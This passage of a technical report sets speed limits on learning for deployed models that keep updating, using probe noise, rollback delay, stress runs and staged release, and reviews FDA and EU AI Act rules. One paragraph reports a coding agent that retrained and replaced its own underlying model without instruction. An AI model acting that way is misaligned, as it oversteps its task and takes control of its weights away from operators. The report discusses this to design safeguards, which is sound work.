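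The response to an alarm can do more damage than the problem that triggered it. In Han and colleagues' system, an alarm made the adaptive layer give more weight to new data, which in effect raised its learning rate. During one brief disturbance in a weather stream, this response made the forecasts diverge for two of the three models. For the third, the final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 when the alarm system was off. Part of the response was to reset the layer's uncertainty estimate. In tests where correct values arrived immediately, removing this reset reduced the number of divergent runs from 60 of 450 to 1. When the values were delayed, 2 of 450 runs diverged with the reset and 3 without it.

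A safer automatic response is to stop updating the model and serve the frozen copy while someone investigates. Han and colleagues found that pausing updates protects the model from bad data but also stops it from adapting to real changes. To decide whether to turn learning back on, the operator can compare the frozen copy with the updated model on newly checked answers.

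## Calculating a speed limit from the time it takes to detect harm

Restoring the released weights limits harm only if the model has not already changed too much by the time the rollback takes effect. How far it can change depends on how fast it learns and how long detection and rollback take. An operator who knows these delays can calculate the fastest acceptable rate of change. The rule below is original to this report, although software operations and adaptive control have similar rules.

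### Deriving the rule

Suppose an operator runs a probe set on the changing model every I updates and rolls the model back if it has lost too much accuracy. Let w be the probe's margin of error, and let r be the worst loss per update seen in stress runs, which are trials on deliberately difficult data. Let R be the number of updates between the probe and the completed rollback. Then

greatest loss ≤ 2w + r(I + R)

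The margin w counts twice because noise can cause errors in both directions. A model that has lost nothing can appear to have lost w, so the alarm threshold must be at least w to avoid constant false alarms. Noise can also hide a loss of w, so a model that has lost 2w may show a loss of only w and pass. If that model then starts losing r per update, the loss continues for I updates until the next probe and for another R updates until the rollback takes effect.

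If T is the largest loss the operator will tolerate, the speed limit is

r ≤ (T − 2w)/(I + R)

The operator chooses the highest learning rate whose stress runs stay within this limit.

R starts when the operator copies the weights for testing, because the live model keeps changing while the probe runs. *Approved Too Late* (2026), which studies language models that approve the actions of self-adjusting systems, similarly measures an approval's age from the observation it was based on. It rounds any fraction of a control step up to a whole step.

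### A worked deployment

In a hypothetical deployment, a model updates once a minute, gives 100 answers between updates and may lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. Each probe asks both the released model and the current one the same 10,000 questions. About 5% of the answers, or 500, have switched between right and wrong. If switches in either direction are equally likely, the net change has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22 answers, which is 0.22 points. Setting w to two standard deviations gives w ≈ 0.45, so noise takes up 2w, or 0.9 points, of the tolerance and leaves 2.1.

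If r is 0.004 points, I + R can be at most 525 updates. Suppose the operator needs 40 updates to run and score the probe, 50 for someone to review the result and 10 to restore the weights, so R = 100. Probes are due every 425 updates, or about every seven hours. If the operator triples the learning rate and r triples too, I + R can be at most 175 updates, and probes are due every 75.

| Case | w (points) | Left for r(I + R) | Largest I + R | Probe interval |
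|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rate | 0.45 | 2.1 | 525 | 425 |
| Triple rate | 0.45 | 2.1 | 175 | 75 |
| Planned rate, w of three standard deviations | 0.67 | 1.66 | 415 | 315 |
| Planned rate, 1,000 questions | 1.41 | 0.17 | 42 | Impossible |
| Triple rate, 20% of answers switching | 0.89 | 1.21 | 100 | Impossible |

With 1,000 questions, the probe is so noisy that the model could exceed the tolerance before a rollback finished, no matter how often the operator ran it. A higher learning rate can also make the probe noisier, as in the last row, because a model that is updated more changes more of its answers.

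A margin of two standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every 44 probes, or every 13 days at the planned rate. A margin of three standard deviations reduces false alarms to about two a year but requires more frequent probes.

The rollback delay limits speed even if the operator probes constantly. With R = 100, r must stay below 0.021 points, and a faster rate requires a quicker rollback. The operator can reduce R to zero by pausing learning whenever a probe starts and resuming only if the model passes. Probes can then be 525 updates apart, although a damaged model still serves users while the staff review the result.

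Each important ability needs its own calculation, and the strictest result sets the limit. Suppose the tolerance for lost refusals is 0.5 points, and 1% of the responses to 10,000 dangerous requests have switched. Then w is 0.2 points, and only 0.1 points of the tolerance remain. If I and R are both 100, r must be at most 0.0005.

### Stress runs

In a stress run, the operator applies the planned update process to a copy of the released model, using inputs likely to do unusual damage, such as wrong labels, long runs of nearly identical inputs, sudden changes of subject, examples with very large gradients and deliberately misleading feedback. Some runs should start from weights that have already drifted, since later updates may do more harm than early ones.

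A loss of 0.004 points from one update is too small to measure with a margin of 0.45. The operator can instead measure the loss over every window of I + R updates and divide the worst loss by the window's length. If the worst loss over 525 updates is 2.1 points, r is 0.004. Adding the 0.45-point margin to that loss raises r to about 0.0049, which reduces I + R to about 430.

### Where the rule fails

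Near a collapse, the loss per update is not proportional to the learning rate, as the steep rise in Llama 3.3's loss after its second step showed. So an operator can't measure r at a low learning rate and scale it up in proportion. The stress runs must include the planned learning rate and some higher ones, to show how close the planned rate is to a collapse.

The loss can also accelerate when the learning rate is constant. Suppose it grows with the fourth power of the number of updates, as one theory of safety loss predicts, and reaches 0.9 points after 1,000 updates. Up to then, no update adds more than 0.0036 points, so an operator who stopped the stress run there would expect a total loss of at most 2.8 points after another 525 updates. The actual total would be 4.9. Stress runs should therefore continue until the loss is well past the tolerance.

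Stress runs may still miss the worst inputs. If 19 stress runs and the live deployment were all random draws from the same conditions, the live deployment would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of them. Live conditions may also differ from those in the stress runs, particularly if users are trying to damage the model.

The rule also does not limit the number of people harmed before rollback. If the loss in the example rises steadily from 0.9 to 3 points over 525 updates, the model gives about 1,000 extra wrong answers. A lasting loss of 0.9 points that the probe never detects would be worse, adding about 1,300 wrong answers a day. The operator can look for such losses by pooling results from several probes, as long as each uses fresh questions. Pooling nine probes cuts w to 0.15 points, but collecting them takes more than two and a half days.

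These figures assume that live requests resemble the probes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real users.

### Published rules that link speed to delay

The same guide contains the closest published equivalent to the speed limit. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a reliability target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and the burn rate is how many times faster than planned the service is using it. The share of the budget used before an alert is the burn rate times the detection time, divided by 30 days. For example, a burn rate of 36 for one hour uses 5%. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses the whole month's budget in 26 seconds, less than the interval between readings in many monitoring systems. The speed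 limit differs from Google's budget because it caps how bad the model can be at any moment, rather than the total failures over a month, and also allows for noise in the probe.

*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves a bound on the detection delay of a program that monitors robot software. If a fault persists, the program reports it within the time the readings take to settle, plus the longest gap between samples, plus the reporting delay. This bound resembles I + R without the time for rollback.

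In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings while operating a machine such as an aircraft. In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) model a pilot who adapts to such an aircraft but reacts late. They prove that errors stay bounded if the delay is below a limit that shrinks as the learning rates rise. At high rates, their condition implies that doubling the rates cuts the permitted delay to about a quarter of its previous value. Higher rates also improve tracking, so they consider the best rates to be those at which the longest permitted delay equals the pilot's actual delay. An operator who picks the highest learning rate that fits a known I + R follows the same logic.

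Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, study gradients calculated from weights that are τ updates old. For convex quadratic losses with largest curvature L, they guarantee convergence at learning rates up to

1/(20L(τ + 1))

With L = 1, this is 0.05 when there is no delay and 0.0005 when the delay is 99 updates. The delay here is in the learning signal, not the monitoring. An operator whose labels arrive late may have to respect both kinds of limit.

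Some designs weaken the trade-off between how fast a controller adapts and how much delay it can tolerate. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* compares a conventional adaptive controller with the L1 controller, which filters the control signal before it reaches the machine. As the adaptation gain (the equivalent of a learning rate) grows, the delay that the conventional controller can tolerate shrinks to zero, while the delay that the L1 controller can tolerate stays above a fixed positive value. *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* proves that a higher gain improves the L1 design's stability margins.

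A deployed model can be separated in a similar way, with one copy learning quickly out of users' reach while users get only versions that have passed the probe. The term r(I + R) then no longer applies to what users receive, and their loss is limited to 2w, as far as the probe can measure it. Cursor already releases its Composer model this way.

Testing first delays useful learning, and the environment may change again before the tests finish. For retrained models, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, therefore require that detecting a change, waiting for labels and passing two trial releases together take less time than the interval between changes. With their default settings, the full cycle takes about 6,390 inputs. A schedule has to meet this deadline and also keep the model's rate of change within the speed limit. If no schedule does both, the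 operator needs faster tests or should leave learning off.

In their experiments on 13 data streams, removing the trial releases, and with them the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 streams when retraining required few resources. Their score counted every error equally, so it would not reflect the value of preventing a rare but serious failure.

### Hard caps, a safety factor and staged release

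If the monitoring breaks down, I grows without limit, so the system should stop learning automatically when a scheduled probe has not passed. Sadeghian and colleagues' system restores the old model if labels for a trial release do not arrive before a deadline. The operator should also set fixed limits on the learning rate, the length of each step and the total displacement or KL divergence, because these still apply if r is wrong. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* provides a precedent, in which a service that has used up its error budget freezes all changes except urgent fixes.

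A small probe run often can catch a collapse between runs of the main probe. With 200 questions and 5% of answers switching, w is 3.2 points, so an alarm set at a drop of that size would usually catch a loss of more than 6.3 points. Running the small probe every 20 updates uses less than half the compute of the main probe. Sadeghian and colleagues also check for collapse without labels. They stop a trial if the new model gives the same answer to every input, the old model's answers vary, and the two models often disagree. Disagreement alone is not enough to show a collapse, because a correct new model will often disagree with an outdated one after the world changes.

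The safety factor allows for stress runs that were too mild. The operator estimates r from some runs and checks the estimate against runs on different data. If the worst new run loses accuracy 1.6 times as fast as predicted, a factor of 2 leaves some room for error. Doubling r to 0.008 cuts I + R to 262 and the probe interval to 162 updates. At triple the learning rate, I + R falls to 87, which is less than the rollback delay, so the operator can't use that rate until rollback is faster.

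A staged release limits how many users a failure can reach. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. In the worked deployment, releasing the learning model to 5% of users would reduce the 1,000 extra wrong answers to about 50. The other users should get the last approved version at the same time so that the operator can compare the two groups, because *Canarying Releases* warns against comparing results from before and after a change. For a model that keeps learning, each stage should last several probe intervals, because the operator is testing the update process as well as a single version.

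*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method for deciding how quickly to expand a release. The operator sets a budget for total harm and a small acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. After each stage, the method estimates the harm so far and calculates the largest next group that keeps the risk within that stage's share of δ. With δ at 5% and four equal shares, each stage can carry a risk of about 1.3%. If the estimated harm has used up the budget, the next group is empty. The operator can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which is useful when the product will change during the release.

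### From stress runs to a rollback drill

After agreeing a tolerance for each ability, the operator can work in this order:

| Step | What the operator does | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stress runs | Finds the worst loss at the planned learning rate and at higher ones | Released weights, update code, inputs, rates, random seeds and worst window for each ability |
| 2. Check runs | Tests the estimate of r on new data | Predicted and actual losses, and the safety factor chosen |
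| 3. Probe trial | Measures noise on slightly changed copies | Number of questions, share of answers switching, w and any false alarms |
| 4. Rollback timing | Restores the approved weights on a test system | Updates needed for scoring, review and restoration |
| 5. Calculation | Sets the learning rate and probe interval | T, w, r, I, R, the safety factor and the approver's name |
| 6. Cap tests | Tries to exceed each cap and switches off the probe | Logs showing that learning stopped each time |
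| 7. First stage | Releases the learning model to a small group | Share of traffic, and errors of the learning and approved models over the same period |
| 8. Rollback drill | Triggers an unannounced alarm before expanding the release | Time and updates taken, identity of the restored weights and their probe results |

The rollback drill has to use the live system. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) defines a rollback by the earlier approved state, the corrective action and a deadline, but notes that formal rules cannot make an impaired platform respond in time. If the drill takes 180 updates instead of the planned 100, the probe interval in the example must fall from 162 updates to 82. The operator should repeat the drill after any change to the serving system.

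The operator also needs a rule for resuming learning after a real rollback, since training on the same data could cause the same failure. In Sadeghian and colleagues' system, the rule depends on the cause of the rollback. If the cause was corrupted data, the system does not retrain until 200 inputs in a row look clean or a long waiting period ends. If the cause was poor performance, it can retrain sooner, provided that accuracy has fallen severely, enough labels are available and the data look clean. In a follow-up test, having separate rules allowed learning to resume when a single fixed waiting period did not.

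### Who may change the learning rate

One named person should have authority to raise the learning rate, and a second person who is not responsible for the model's performance targets should approve each increase. Anyone on duty should be able to lower the rate or stop learning without permission. Software that adjusts the rate automatically should work only below the approved maximum.

Any change that could increase r should require the same approval, even if η stays the same. Examples include higher momentum, a different optimiser, more steps per input, more trainable weights and a new source of training data. After such a change, the operator should repeat the stress runs before using the old limit.

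The limit does not hold if another process can replace the weights, because r describes only the update process used in the stress runs, and a single replacement can change the model by any amount. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent on a routine maintenance task had retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being instructed to.

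Only the approved update process should therefore have permission to write new weights, and no AI agent should be able to change that permission. The update process can also sign each version cryptographically, so the serving system can reject weights without a valid signature. If unapproved weights are deployed anyway, the operator should restore the last approved version and discard any probe results obtained since that version was replaced.

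## Legal rules for systems that change after approval

A test before release shows only what a model could do on the day of the test, as a columnist in Mint points out. If the law required a new approval for every change, a model that updates once a minute would need 1,440 approvals a day. Without any further approval, though, an operator could get a cautious model approved and then let it become a different one. American and European lawmakers have reached similar compromises, in which the original approval also covers changes the developer described in advance.

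### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must generally return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the FDA expects from these plans. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Although the guidance is not binding, a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation, and the FDA can seek seizure of the device or an injunction.

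The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This description must include whether software or people will implement each change, whether all devices will get the same change or each hospital will get its own version, and how often updates will happen.

The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer must fix the acceptance criteria in advance and compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original reveals a slow decline that would be too small to notice from one version to the next. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.

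The last part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, describes how one change affects another, and estimates the effect of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. One retrained model meets these criteria, so the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Another turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability.

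The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, so the summary may omit the learning rate and other training settings.

### Automatic updates under the FDA's guidance

The FDA includes "continuous learning" in its guidance and accepts that systems could update once a year or less, adapt continuously during use, or fall anywhere in between. However, it considers automatic updates more complex and says only that it will consider plans that include them. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying.

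The testing rules are hard to apply to a model that learns while it serves patients. If every weight change counts as a separate modification, each must pass its tests before release, which rules out most carry-over adaptation. A manufacturer could argue that the approved modification is the learning process itself, within fixed limits, but it would have to persuade the FDA that those limits keep every permitted version safe. It is easier to let a separate copy learn, then release only the versions that pass.

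Frequent testing also makes a reused test set less reliable. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse one how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. A probe every 425 minutes, as in the worked deployment, would run more than 1,200 times a year. If the developers adjusted the system after each result, its scores could improve without any benefit to patients. Testing on new cases reduces this risk, but a hospital may have few with reliable diagnoses.

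The FDA also asks how users will see which version produced a result. A system that changes every minute could label each answer with the time and an identifier for the current weights, and save enough versions to investigate an injury later.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Many of the EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, and AI that protects health or safety in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user.

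Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change is substantial if it may affect the system's compliance with the Act, as a new software architecture might, or if the system's intended purpose changes. Under the Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

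Nobody can list in advance the weights a model will learn from future data, but the provider can specify the update method, the kinds of data, the permitted range of performance and the maximum distance from the assessed model. Specifying these seems the most workable reading of "pre-determined", since the exemption covers changes in performance as well as in the system. A model can behave badly even within the distance limit, so a provider that relies on the exemption still needs continuing tests to show that performance has stayed within the specified range.

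Responsibility for a system can also move to another company that modifies it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European policy think tank CERRE, says that such a company may become the system's new provider if the result is high-risk. CERRE wants clearer rules on when this happens and what the new provider must do. The uncertainty could affect a customer who raises the learning rate or supplies unusual training data, because these changes may go beyond what the original provider assessed.

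### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also address any feedback loops that arise this way with suitable measures.

Suppose a hiring model wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one college, and then learns from the records of people the company hired. Few applicants from that college get jobs, so the new data contain little evidence that could correct the mistake. If the model also treats every rejected applicant as a bad match, its scores for applicants from that college will fall further. A lower learning rate only delays this, so the provider also needs evidence that does not depend on the model's choices, such as independent reviews of a random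 sample of rejected applicants.

The article sets no maximum learning rate and no numerical limit on the strength of a loop. A provider would have to show that it had taken whatever measures were reasonably possible.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules shortly before they were due to take effect. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, and duties already in force still apply.

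| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Already apply |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, including the duty on feedback loops | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

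Article 43 has little practical effect yet, because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that an assessment would check. The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43 itself.

In the European Union, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a change in weights alone would count as such a change. A provider could argue that a system designed to learn keeps the same design as it learns, but that argument would be weaker if the provider also changed the update method or the system's purpose. It is safer to plan for full compliance from the date the rules begin to apply.

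### Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies often adapt them. The Commission's guidelines treat these companies differently from the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original developer is always part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. So however much the model learns in use, the law treats it as the same model, and the developer keeps its existing duties.

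A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

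A company that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, usually with limited duties. It must document its own modification, summarise the extra training data and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

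Few systems that learn in use would reach the threshold soon. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and an operator trains all its weights on a billion tokens of live traffic a day, at the same compute per token. The operator would reach the threshold, a third of the original compute, after 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. At 10 billion tokens a day, it would take 500 days. An operator should add up the compute from all its updates, because no single update would come close to the threshold.

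The learning rate does not affect this calculation, because a large step takes no more compute than a small one. The threshold also does not account for the loss of safety behaviour, which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples caused in one test.

A columnist in Mint argues that thresholds based on compute or model size will fail once models learn in use. The columnist cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model with a billion weights wrote its own training notes and updated itself on them, raising its score on a set of puzzles from zero to over 70%. This result shows that size can be a poor guide to what a model will be able to do after further training. However, the task was narrow, so the result does not show that a small model can match a large one across many dangerous abilities.

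An operator that stays below the one-third compute threshold can expect to avoid these duties in most cases, even if its model has changed a great deal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold. Defenders of the present rules can reply that compute is only one of the tests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) is more flexible than the FAQ and describes the assessment of a significant change as case by case, which would leave room to act on a small update with a large effect.

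The high-risk rules depend on how a system is used, not on its size, so a small model that ranks job applicants will face the same requirements as a large one. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release, and one reason for this duty is that some systems continue to learn, according to the recital on monitoring on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Change plans and monitoring can catch a decline in performance that a compute threshold would miss.

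The rules leave a gap for general assistants outside the high-risk categories. The Mint column describes a hypothetical law firm whose model learns from every opinion and correction until it becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit. If the firm uses the model only for ordinary commercial advice, the model may fall below the compute threshold and outside the high-risk rules. Closing this gap would require rules that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability, with tests repeated as the model learns.

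### When laboratories test a changed model again

Some frontier laboratories have set triggers for retesting models based on time as well as compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better training methods, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies.

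A time trigger covers a model that improves with little compute, but three months is a long interval for a system that keeps learning during deployment. A model that updates once a minute makes about 130,000 updates in three months and about 260,000 in six. These policies were written for developers who train a model in stages, and an operator of a live system would need much more frequent checks.

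### Turning a change plan into a speed limit

None of these rules sets a maximum speed of change. The FDA requires a manufacturer to state how often it expects to update a device, but does not limit how often it updates the device or how large each update is. The European exemption depends on whether the provider foresaw and assessed a change, so a permitted change could take an hour or a year.

The speed of change still affects whether an operator can keep its promises about results. If the operator in the worked deployment ran the probe only once every 90 days, the worst loss per update would have to stay below about 0.000016 points, roughly 1/250 of the limit under the seven-hour schedule.

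A manufacturer can make its own limits on how fast a model changes enforceable by writing them into a change control plan. The plan could set the maximum effective learning rate, step length and distance from the approved model, as well as the probe interval and the time allowed for rollback. If the FDA authorises the plan, breaking those limits departs from the authorisation. In Europe, a provider could put the same limits in the technical documentation that supports its conformity assessment, which would help show that it had determined the changes in advance.

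The columnist in Mint prefers liability. Developers would have to build safety behaviour that survives further learning, and deployers would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took. This would give operators a financial reason to keep a model's learning slow without requiring lawmakers to set a numerical limit. But it could make a hospital pay for a weakness in the released model that it had no practical way to discover. The scheme would work better if developers had to disclose the learning rates, kinds of data and numbers of updates at which their tests showed that safety training survives.
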